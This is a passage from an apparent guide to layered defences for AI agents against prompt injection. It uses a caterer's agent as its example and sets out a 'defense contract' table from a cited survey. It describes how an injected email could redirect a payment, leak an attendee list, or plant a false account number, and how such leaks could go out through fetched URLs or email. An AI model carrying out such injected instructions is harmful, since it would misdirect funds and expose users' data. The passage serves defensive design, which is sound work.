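Adding layers can create false confidence. Willison writes that the phrase "defense in depth" always sounds good but worries him. A team that counts seven layers may give its agent more power than it would with one, even if six of them stop few attacks. Layers can also hide each other's faults. If a gate blocks every attack, nobody may notice that the filter in front of it has stopped working.

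The best reason to add a layer is evidence that it catches attacks the existing layers miss. Removing a permission often takes less work than adding a layer. If a caterer's agent never needs to send attachments outside the company, blocking such attachments protects the attendee list better than having a third model read the email.

### Stating what a layer does

A precise description of each layer makes gaps and overlaps easier to find. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on systems with several agents, proposes a "defense contract" of five questions, which also apply to a single agent. The table gives the answers for two layers that might protect the caterer's payment.

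| Question | Rule on vendor accounts | Injection classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Path target: which attack must it stop? | A payment to an account the attacker chose | An injected instruction reaching the planner |
| Observation: what information does it receive? | The proposed account and the vendor records | The text of the email |
| Intervention: what can it change, and when? | It refuses the call before the bank receives it | It withholds the email before the planner reads it |
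| Trust boundary: what must work correctly? | The gate, the vendor records and control of the bank credentials | The classifier's judgement and the software that passes it every email |
| Recovery: what is possible after a failure? | Staff can ask the bank to recall the payment | Later checks can still block a harmful call |

As the answers on path target show, neither layer is designed to stop a registered caterer from charging too much. The vendor rule also does not protect the attendee list. According to the survey, blocking one step of an attack does not protect the system if another route leads to the same harm.

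Comparing the layers' answers on trust boundaries helps to find failures they could share. These two layers have little in common, but if two judges were built on the same model, that model would appear in the answers for both.

Recovery has been directly tested less than prevention, according to the survey. To recover from an attack, staff have to remove its source and correct any false information the agent saved. If the agent has already saved a false account number from the caterer's email, they have to delete the email and also find and correct every copy of the number.

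OpenAI's safeguard on links aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address it fetches. OpenAI states that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An injection on that page could still lead the agent to email the same data, so another layer has to guard against leaks by email.
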